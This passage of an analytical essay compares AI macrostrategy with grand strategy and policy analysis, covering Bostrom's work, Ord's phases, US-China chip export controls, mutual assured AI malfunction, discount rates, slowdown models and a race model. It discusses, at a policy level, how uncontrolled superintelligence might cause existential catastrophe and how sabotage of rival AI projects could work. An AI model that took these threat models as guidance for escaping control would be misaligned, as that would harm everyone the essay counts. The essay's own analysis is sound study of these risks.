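In American debates about containment, "we" meant the United States. It is much less clear who "we" are in macrostrategy. When Bostrom discussed in 2014 whether "we" should develop nanotechnology, he had to add that he might mean the people in the room, people in Britain, or the Western democracies. These groups have different options, since a roomful of philosophers can publish a paper or give some money away, while a group of governments can ban an experiment.

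The two fields also differ over whose good counts. Suppose a policy would raise a country's chance of winning a technological contest from 50% to 70%, but also raise the risk of human extinction from 1% to 2%. An official who cares mainly about the contest might accept the policy, but it is clearly bad under Bostrom's maxipok rule. The contrast isn't absolute, since a state can have humanitarian goals too, as Roland points out.

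A grand strategist normally has an opponent who watches and adapts, but many of the dangers that macrostrategists study don't adapt. An asteroid doesn't change course because someone has built a telescope, and a technical problem in AI safety doesn't get harder because more people work on it. Companies and governments developing AI do respond to one another, however, so the second and fourth steps of the grand strategist's procedure matter there too.

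The largest difference is who can carry out the conclusions. Eisenhower could order his officials to rely more on nuclear weapons, but nobody can order humanity to develop one technology before another. If strategy means directing resources one commands, most macrostrategy is at best advice to strategists.

One answer is that grand strategy isn't only for states. The historian Beverly Gage, then director of Yale's grand strategy programme, suggests this in *The Blob and the Mob* (Public Seminar, 2021), where she treats grand strategy as a method that social movements can use too. She observes that movements have no army or tax collectors and often no agreed leader, yet abolitionists and suffragists argued at length about ends, means and timing. But a movement's members can coordinate, for example by agreeing to march on the same day, while the readers of a macrostrategy paper may never meet.

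A better answer is that different people can act on the same conclusion without any of them commanding the others. If more work on controlling AI is desirable, a philanthropist can fund it, a researcher can switch to it, and a government can require companies to do it. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* accordingly defines AI macrostrategy as the study of how to prioritise resources "on the current margin", meaning how to use the next bit of money or effort somebody has.

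This works as long as the separate contributions add up, but they don't always. Suppose two donors both conclude that the leading AI project should be far ahead of the next one. Each gives money to a different careful company, and the two companies end up almost level, which is the opposite of what both donors wanted. Reaching a goal like this requires someone to coordinate the contributions.

### Ord's grand strategy for humanity

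Toby Ord, then a researcher at FHI, borrowed the term in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, to propose a grand strategy for humanity in three phases. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then enter the "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. It should set about achieving its potential only after that.

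Ord considers whether people should hurry instead, since the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year. He rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the fraction lost each year is small. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2003 for putting safety before speed.

Ord's proposal reverses the usual order of a grand strategy. Kennan started with a view of what he wanted to happen to the Soviet Union. Ord leaves the final end open until the second phase and asks people to protect their ability to choose it. This makes sense if people don't yet know what to aim for, and it lets those who disagree about the best future cooperate on the first phase. But it is hard to see who would enforce the order of the phases. A country or company with very powerful AI might start shaping the long-term future before anyone had finished reflecting, and humanity has no government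 to stop it. In Silove's terms, Ord has offered a principle, which somebody else would have to turn into plans.

### A lead for safety and a lead for advantage

Macrostrategy and grand strategy overlap most on the question of who should be ahead in AI. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom asked how far ahead of its nearest competitor the first successful AI project should be. His best guess was "a lot of lead, many years ideally", so that the project could slow down at the end and add safety measures. A project two years ahead could spend eighteen months on safety and still finish first, while a project two months ahead would have to choose between doing that safety work and finishing first.

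The United States has sought a lead for a different reason. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences for some chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce this rule, and as of June 2026 it had not issued a replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026).

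The administration also relaxed the restrictions on China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States.

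In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the rules on physical exports did not prevent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China and Russia must identify who is using the chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, refers to "super intelligence" chips in its announcement (2026), but the term is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI and does not mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

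China has responded, as rivals in grand strategy usually do. It set up its own import licences for the H200, and by the time the first chips arrived in August, Chinese-made ones dominated the market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three days later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed the shortage of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, but said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his account is weak evidence. If the controls push China to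 build a larger chip industry than it otherwise would have, they may lengthen the American lead for some years and shorten it later.

Bostrom was asking about the gap between the first project and the second. Both may be American, so his answer does not necessarily support the controls. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of another American company and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the controls stretch the nine months to eighteen, the leader still has only three months to spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it. It would gain more time only if the American companies agreed to slow down together, or their government made them.

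The leader would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead by slowing down for safety. For Bostrom, a lead that will never be used this way has lost most of its point. But Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, slowing down would give up some of the protection that the controls are supposed to provide.

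*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* discusses a similar choice between companies. Speeding up a developer with better values makes it more likely to finish first, but it also intensifies the race and leaves less time to solve the technical problems. Slowing down a less careful developer largely avoids both effects. This is a reason to prefer export controls to a subsidy for American AI companies, for example. This reason holds only if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones and China doesn't race harder in response.

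### When a lead provokes an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is much closer to traditional grand strategy. They argue that a state about to gain sole control of superintelligence would threaten all its rivals, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Those rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it could deter any state from trying to dominate. They also want governments to make more AI chips at home and keep them away from terrorists.

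If they are right, a lead of many years may be impossible to keep, because a rival that saw it growing would attack before the leader reached the point where Bostrom wanted it to slow down. He had considered what the leader might do with its lead, but his brief answer in the talk left out how a frightened rival government might respond.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a government may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. Sabotage might also only delay a project, which could restart somewhere safer. These are good reasons to doubt that the standoff would be stable, but a long lead could still be dangerous, because a government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is might attack too soon.

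The two countries have also begun to cooperate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The safety channel could make sabotage less likely if each side used it to show how far its projects had advanced. But a government that wants to preserve its lead has a reason to keep its progress secret, and Bessent insisted that the November agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

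## Policy analysis: comparing options for a client

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI, or make its own safer, still has to work out whether a particular rule would help and what its downsides would be. Policy analysts do this work, usually for a client, such as a minister, who sets the aim and has the power to act on their advice.

Eugene Bardach, who taught public policy at Berkeley, set out a well-known procedure in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*. Here are his eight steps, with an invented example in which a transport minister wants fewer deaths on country roads:

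1. Define the problem. "Too many people die on country roads" is better than "there are too few speed cameras", which assumes the answer.
2. Assemble evidence, such as where the crashes happen and why.
3. Construct alternatives, say speed cameras, crash barriers or carrying on as before.
4. Select criteria. This minister cares about deaths, cost and journey times.
5. Project the outcome of each alternative, which Bardach considers the hardest step. Suppose cameras would cost £10 million and save 15 lives, while barriers would cost £40 million and save 30.
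6. Confront the trade-offs. Barriers save 15 more lives for another £30 million, or £2 million per extra life.
7. Decide. If the minister would pay more than £2 million to save a life, the answer is barriers.
8. Tell the story, so that the client can follow the reasoning and explain it to others.

In the fifth step, the analyst makes conditional forecasts, and in the next two, the analyst judges whether each option is worth having and which is best. Policy analysts therefore routinely judge signs and priorities, so doing this isn't enough to make macrostrategy distinct. Analysts do use a slightly different test for a good sign than Bostrom, who asked whether we would want more of something if it were free, because they subtract the cost first.

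A larger difference is where the objectives come from. British officials must follow the Green Book, the government's guidance on appraisal, for proposals that involve significant public spending, and should also use it for regulations. According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the guidance helps them compare ways of achieving the government's objectives but does not set them. Bostrom's procedure begins with the question of what the objectives should be, which the Green Book leaves to ministers.

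### Pounds now and pounds later

In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a money value on every effect of a policy, including lives saved and hours lost in traffic, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Effects that arrive in different years first have to be made comparable. Analysts do this by discounting:

present value = net benefit in year t / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the discount rate. At 3.5%, £103.50 next year is worth £100 today. Over long periods, the choice of rate greatly affects present values, as the table shows for constant rates.

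| Discount rate | Value today of £1 billion in 50 years | Value today of £1 billion in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | £34 million | £1,300 |
| 3.5% | £179 million | £1 million |
| 3% | £228 million | £2.7 million |
| 1.5% | £475 million | £51 million |
| 0% | £1 billion | £1 billion |

The main British discount rate was 3.5% until 2026. The Treasury announced a cut to 3% that September, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and the Chancellor confirmed it in the October Budget. In the United States, the Biden administration adopted a main rate of 2% in 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to bring back the 2003 version, which uses both 3% and 7%.

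In a written question recorded in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an MP asked how the new discount rate would alter the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the islands. The government replied that the payments were still about £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the calculation of their present value had changed. If the payments were equal each year and the rate stayed constant over the 99 years, their present value would rise from about £2.8 billion to £3.2 billion. The undiscounted total is £10 billion.

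The cut followed an independent review by two economists, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They explain that the old rate had three parts:

3.5% = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1%

The first 0.5% is for "pure time preference", giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. The middle term reflects growth. If people become 2% richer every year, an extra pound will matter less to people in the future than it does to us. The last 1% was for catastrophic risk, including some unstated allowance for existential risk. Building this risk into the rate is awkward because it treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, when a policy might change it.

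Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but justified it differently, on the grounds that most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. Some projects, such as preparations for a pandemic, are most valuable in a disaster, so they recommended a rate of only 1.5% for these. They also wanted both rates to fall for benefits more than 30 years away. On their schedules, £1 billion in 125 years would be worth about £45 million today if it came from an ordinary project and about £280 million if from pandemic preparedness.

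They recommended no standard rate beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound until they dominate the answer. They advised analysts to study the effects on people's welfare directly, both over those periods and for projects large enough that they might change the economy's growth rate. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

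An official using Bostrom's formula for delaying AI would need a lower discount rate, x, than the Treasury's 3%. Most of that 3% reflects growth and the riskiness of ordinary projects, and only 0.5% marks down people's welfare for coming later. With x at 0.5 and the other existential risks at 0.1% a year, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of the AI transition by more than 0.6 percentage points. With x at 3, the reduction would have to exceed 3.1 points.

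### Where the usual measures stop working

When Bostrom compared economists' measures of progress to a chess program's score, he defended the measures by saying that "we know that these things tend to be good, or we think so". We know this from experience. Chess players know that an extra queen tends to win because they have seen how millions of games ended. Economists have seen many countries get richer and their people live longer, so a finance ministry can reasonably treat growth as good. But nobody has seen how a civilisation's whole history turns out, which is why Bostrom put a question mark next to economic growth on his list of signposts.

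Bostrom thought that the best future would need a great deal of technology, insight and cooperation. People might still want enough peace and understanding in place before the most dangerous technologies arrive. Growth probably helps with all three, but it may bring the technology first. Someone deciding how fast a country should build AI data centres has to consider this problem, while a minister choosing between two bypasses can ignore it because neither road will noticeably change the order.

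### Directions for people who disagree

Analysts also need to advise clients who have different values. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) proposes a way to do this for a world on the verge of superintelligence. The paper assumes that superintelligence may arrive this century, without arguing that this is probable. Readers who reject the assumption can treat the rest as "a (possibly thought-provoking) intellectual exercise".

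Authors who recommend policies usually either defend one set of values or work out what each of several sets implies. Bostrom and colleagues instead asked how the arrival of superintelligence should shift people's policy positions from wherever they are now. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, like a wind map whose arrows show which way the air is moving. In their version, each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

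The main example is economic equality. Let X be the emphasis someone thinks governments should give it today, and Y the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The task is to find a function f such that the person should give equality an emphasis of f(X) once Y holds. Suppose a free-market liberal gives equality 1 point, a socialist gives it 7, and f adds 2. Their new figures are 3 and 9, so they disagree as much as before, but both now give equality more emphasis.

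Several features of Y might justify the move. Income from wages is spread more evenly than income from capital, so inequality is likely to grow if machines replace most workers and more income goes to the machines' owners. Nobody yet knows who will create superintelligence, and most people gain less from a second fortune than from a first, so they have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share the winnings, much as people buy insurance.

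The third reason is that generosity would be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. The world economy would have to be about 75 times larger, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries. Either increase is roughly six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled about every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level AI, the economy might double every year or even every month.

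The exact form of f matters, because if f doubled X instead of adding to it, someone who now gives equality no weight would still give it none. The argument from cheapness has the same limitation, because someone who sees nothing good in equality won't want it even if it is cheap. The insurance argument could persuade even that person, but only while the winner is unknown, because a company that was sure of winning would have no reason to buy the insurance.

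When helping people becomes very cheap, the best aim can also change. It makes little difference to the world's poor whether a poor country gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing. But if a country were rich enough to end world poverty with 0.1% of its income, going from 0% to 0.1% could matter more than going from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that preventing generosity from falling to zero would then be more important than raising its average level.

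They derive other directions in the same way. Superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so everyone should share in the benefits. Governments would need rules about creating digital minds, because these minds could be copied quickly and people could otherwise win elections by copying voters. Governments would also need to make decisions faster than ordinary treaties allow.

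They deliberately leave out one kind of shift. Superintelligence might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other. The shift toward attacking would then apply to both countries, but neither would want both to follow it. A grand strategist advising one of the countries could not so easily ignore its reason to attack.

The method fails when the circumstances push people with different values in unrelated directions. The function f would then be "nothing more than a lookup table", with a separate entry for each ideology. Analysts would have to go back to defending one set of values or working through several sets in turn.

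People with different values may disagree about whether computer hardware should advance faster. The policy goals that Bostrom and colleagues list include more work on safety, which is a reason for slower hardware progress, and AI progress fast enough to benefit people now alive, which is a reason for faster hardware progress. They say that how much weight to give to speed depends on a person's values, and that people who care a lot about their own long-term survival may want AI soon enough to save them. Bostrom's comparison of the person-affecting and impersonal standards showed a similar disagreement.

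Even where all the arrows point the same way, a client could not yet use them as advice. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work and expect them to depend on who is acting. Their directions also apply only if superintelligence is coming. Two finance ministers could accept every arrow and still give preparations very different priority if one put the chance of superintelligence at 1% and the other at 60%.

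### Saving the people alive today

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may be enough on its own to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it is, "even if future generations do not matter at all".

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

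1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people, which gives the average American a 1.03% chance of dying in one within ten years. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk at about 1%, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Suppose a programme would reduce the risk over the decade from 1.85% to 1.75%. It might pay for better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, all of which the authors discuss. Each American's chance of being killed would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, which means 170,000 fewer expected deaths in a population of 340 million. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that the US Department of Transportation uses,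 the benefit is $2.2 trillion before discounting, so the programme would be worth having even if it cost hundreds of billions.

The inputs are open to challenge. Ord's percentages are one person's judgments, and the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament were less worried than the experts. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, which some scientists doubt. But their conclusion can hold even if the inputs are far off. If the true risk were a tenth as high and the programme reduced it by the same proportion, the benefit would still be $220 billion. The estimate of how much any programme would reduce the risk is weaker, because nobody can observe the catastrophes it prevents.

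Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out. Someone who thinks it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never lived should accept extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in existential risk. Most voters would refuse, so a democratic government can't base its policy on that view. Shulman and Thornley believe a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They want longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, to commit to it in politics.

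Longtermist values would still strengthen the case for some measures. Shulman and Thornley mention refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. A refuge that holds a few thousand people does little for the hundreds of millions outside it, so it looks like a poor way to save present lives, but it might prevent the catastrophe from ending in extinction. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges if longtermists can persuade enough people to pay for them.

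This is a good argument against a deep difference between the two fields, at least for pandemics and nuclear war. Preventing either benefits both people alive today and later generations, so the two kinds of analyst agree that prevention is good and differ mainly on how much to spend on it. The argument works less well for delaying AI, because people alive today may lose something by waiting that later generations would not.

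### Choosing without a forecast

Some policy analysts also do without point predictions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, sets out a method now usually called robust decision making. Lempert and his colleagues start with a policy and use computer models to search thousands of possible futures for those in which it does badly. They then try to repair the policy and search again. Most analysts instead predict what will happen first and then look for the best policy.

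They judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. Suppose a town needs a sea wall but doesn't know how fast the sea will rise. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations strong enough to add height later. The invented figures below are net benefits in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
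|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 4 | −20 | 26 |
| High wall | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Low wall with strong foundations | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The third plan is best in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two. Lempert and his colleagues likewise found that policies designed to adapt tended to be more robust than fixed ones.

Analysts can introduce probabilities at the end. Suppose the town's engineers rule out a medium rise in sea level. The cheap low wall is then better than the third plan only if the chance of a fast rise is below 4%. Councillors who could never agree on a sea-level forecast might easily agree that the chance is above 4%. This is an advantage over scenario exercises that leave out probabilities.

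Policy analysis and futures studies can also do without point predictions, so this doesn't distinguish macrostrategy from either. Robust decision making does have a weakness against existential dangers, because an adaptive plan depends on seeing trouble in time to respond. The town can raise its wall after a bad storm, but nobody would be left to adjust a policy after human extinction.

### A cost-benefit analysis of a rule on AI chips

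Suppose an American official has to assess a rule that limits sales of the most advanced AI chips. Superintelligence would arrive in ten years without the rule and in eleven years with it. The rule would cost chip makers and their customers $50 billion a year for five years. These figures are invented. The present value of the cost is $229 billion at a discount rate of 3% and $205 billion at 7%.

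The benefit is a lower risk that superintelligence kills everyone. The official has no reliable estimate of the reduction but can work out, as with the sea wall, how large it would have to be. At $13 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $4,420 trillion, or about $3,290 trillion when discounted over ten years at 3%. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the risk by 0.007 percentage points, or 7 in 100,000. At 7%, the figure is 0.009 points, so the choice between the two American rates makes little difference over ten years.

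What the official decides to count matters far more. If superintelligence would bring much better medicine, people whom that medicine could have saved would die during a year's delay. About 3 million Americans die each year.

| What the official counts against the rule | Reduction in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Costs to chip makers and their customers | 0.007 |
| Those costs, and a tenth of the year's deaths | 0.1 |
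| Those costs, and all of the year's deaths | 0.9 |

The last row is close to Bostrom's figure of about one percentage point on the person-affecting standard. An official who used only standard methods and was optimistic about medicine could therefore reject a delay that Bostrom would welcome.

The table leaves out other existential risks that a safe superintelligence might end. If those risks total 0.1% a year, they would add 0.1 points to each row. On the impersonal standard, the total would be little more than 0.1 points, because a year's deaths and the industry's losses are tiny compared with humanity's whole future. A rule that reduced the risk by half a point would then pass easily on that standard but fail for an official who used the last row.

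The official would also have to consider how well the rule would work and compare it with alternatives. If foreign chip makers filled the gap, the rule might delay AI by only a month or two and still cost American companies as much. Compulsory safety tests might reduce risk as much as the rule for $5 billion, without delaying AI by a year. They would then be the better choice, even if Bostrom was right that slower hardware is good.

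## Whether a sign can be known without a prediction

An official choosing between a chip rule and compulsory safety tests has to know roughly how much each would reduce the risk. Someone who only wants to know whether slower chips would be good or bad can manage with less information. The definition of expected value shows how much less. An action changes expected value by:

change = sum over outcomes of [P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)] × value of outcome

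If the total is positive, the action has a favourable sign. Both probabilities are conditional forecasts, so judging a sign generally requires predicting something. Bostrom accepted this in 2009, writing that "in a strict sense" meaningful decisions always require prediction. People lift a glass of water because they predict that drinking will quench their thirst. But the formula requires only probabilities, not point predictions.

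Some judgments don't require the full formula. If only two outcomes matter, an OK future and an existential catastrophe, maxipok agrees with expected value. Anyone who prefers an OK future then needs to know only whether an action raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. With a third outcome, the value of each outcome matters again. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of catastrophe (worth 0) by 2 percentage points and the chance of an excellent future (worth 100) by 4 points, while raising the chance of a mediocre future by 6 points. If the mediocre future is worth 50, the policy loses 1 unit of expected value. If it is worth 80, the policy gains 0.8.

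### A five-year slowdown

In an example with invented figures, superintelligent AI would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and a five-year slowdown would give safety researchers time to cut this to 8%. But during those five years, humanity would still face other existential risks, with a combined probability of s per year, that a safe AI would have ended.

| Other risks per year (s) | Chance of survival without the slowdown | Chance of survival with it |
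|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.92 × 0.999⁵ = 91.5% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.92 × 0.995⁵ = 89.7% |

The slowdown is good in the first row and bad in the second. The two options are equal when 0.92 × (1 − s)⁵ = 0.90, which gives an s of about 0.44%.

This calculation doesn't require an arrival date for AI. If AI would otherwise arrive in T years, humanity has to survive the other risks for those T years with or without the slowdown. Both chances of survival are therefore multiplied by (1 − s)ᵀ, so the larger one stays larger whatever the value of T.

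*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) makes Bostrom's rule for delaying AI more exact. Waiting helps as long as the yearly relative growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. For example, if the chance of a safe transition rises from 90% to 92% over five years, the relative gain is 2.2%, or about 0.44% a year. If the danger from AI falls by a tenth each year and the other risks are 0.1% a year, Binder's rule is to wait until the danger from AI has fallen to about 1%.

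### How timing can still matter

The date is irrelevant only because the example keeps the other figures the same whenever AI arrives, and in practice they may vary. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a delay also exposes humanity to step risks from other technologies. If a new kind of weapon would appear three years into the slowdown, the sign could change. The analyst would need to know that the weapon would come between the earlier and later arrival of AI, but not the actual years.

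The stage at which a slowdown happens can also reverse its sign. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company during an 18-month "takeoff" from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A pause gives researchers time to learn, which makes every later model safer, but the current model remains dangerous while they do so:

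value of a month's pause = (knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger during the pause

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe. On this scale, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.386. At the start of the takeoff, pausing for a month of safety research would reduce all later danger by about 8.6%, or 0.119, while the month itself would add only 0.002. A pause becomes less valuable as development continues and does net harm after about 16 months, because by then the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause is harmful at any stage.

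A company can use this result without predicting the year, by trying to observe which stage it has reached and pausing when the conditions are right. One of the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) likewise replaces a fixed launch date with a policy of launching if safety tests go well and continuing to work if they don't.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on how people bring it about. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, governments might exempt military projects, or continued progress in chips might create a hardware overhang. In the five-year example, a well-run slowdown might lower the risk from 10% to 8%, while a badly run one might raise it to 11%. "Is a slowdown good?" would then have no single answer, because different slowdowns would have different signs.

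### When a sign is secure

A sign is secure if every plausible set of inputs puts the answer on the same side of the threshold. The table shows how the threshold in the five-year example depends on how much progress safety researchers make.

| AI risk after the slowdown (10% without it) | The slowdown is good if s is below |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.11% |
| 9% | 0.22% |
| 8% | 0.44% |
| 5% | 1.08% |

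Suppose people disagree about both inputs but agree that s is between 0.05% and 0.3% and that the slowdown would cut the AI risk to between 5% and 8.5%. Only the least favourable combination, 8.5% and 0.3%, needs testing. If the risk falls to 8.5%, the slowdown is good as long as s is below 0.33%, so it is good on every view in the group. If one member thinks the risk might fall only to 9%, the sign is no longer certain.

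The economist Charles Manski treats missing data in a similar way. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover after a treatment, 30 do not, and 10 disappear. The recovery rate must be between 60% and 70%. If 50% of an untreated group recovers, the treatment looks helpful whatever happened to the missing 10 patients. If 65% of the untreated group recovers, the sign of the treatment's effect is unknown.

Manski also shows that when people choose their own treatment, researchers can establish the sign of its effect only by adding assumptions. Nobody sees how the treated patients would have done without the treatment, or how the others would have done with it. Without assumptions about these unseen outcomes, the possible effect always ranges from harmful to helpful. Macrostrategists are in a worse position because they have seen no civilisation go through the transition to superintelligence, with or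 without a slowdown. Their ranges of possible effects come almost entirely from argument, and forecasters' record on AI suggests that people draw such ranges too narrowly.

Testing only the two ends of a range can also give the wrong answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains a formula for how long people now alive can expect to live if AI launches after a given delay. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with a safe one. The table applies his formula to the choice of whether to lengthen a one-year delay to five years, for an AI that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone.

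| Fall in AI risk each year | Expected years of life, one-year delay | Expected years of life, five-year delay | Is the longer delay better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 691 | 653 | No |
| 20% | 820 | 1,038 | Yes |
| 90% | 1,298 | 1,240 | No |

The longer delay is worthwhile only at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, the extra four years achieve little, and when it is very fast, the AI is nearly safe after one year. Someone who tested only rates of 1% and 90%, and found that the longer delay wasn't worthwhile at either, might wrongly conclude that the sign is the same at every rate.

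The standard of value can matter more than any of these inputs. Bostrom's formula uses the person-affecting standard. On his assumptions, the slowdown that cuts the AI risk from 10% to 8% would reduce life expectancy from 1,260 years to about 1,141, because nearly 12% of the people now alive would die while waiting. The impersonal standard favours the same slowdown as long as s is below 0.44%. An analyst could therefore be sure of the sign under each standard and still have no answer for someone undecided between them. Bostrom had also planned to analyse timing under the impersonal standard, but he writes in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this for future work "which might never get done".

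Being confident that a quantity lies within some range can be enough to know that a policy can meet set limits, as well as to know the sign of its effect. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month without delaying any stage of AI by more than a year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. In his scenario, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, but doing safety research first can meet both if it is at least 69% as productive. A regulator who is confident of 69% or more doesn't need the exact figure, much as in robust decision making.

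### A race without dates

FHI had used a model to find signs in this way in 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
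3. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

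The simplest case is one where nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Beating a rival is worth safety × e, since the rival's AI would have been equally safe. The cost is an extra chance d of causing a disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and cost balance when:

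safety = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know their own skill, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
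|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But the third row shows that when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, telling every team about its rivals can be safer than letting each team know only its own strength.

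The other results also mostly give the direction of an effect. Less enmity is always better, and so is a technology in which skill matters more. Fewer teams are usually better, but not always. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when µ is 5. When µ is 5, only weak teams gamble, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

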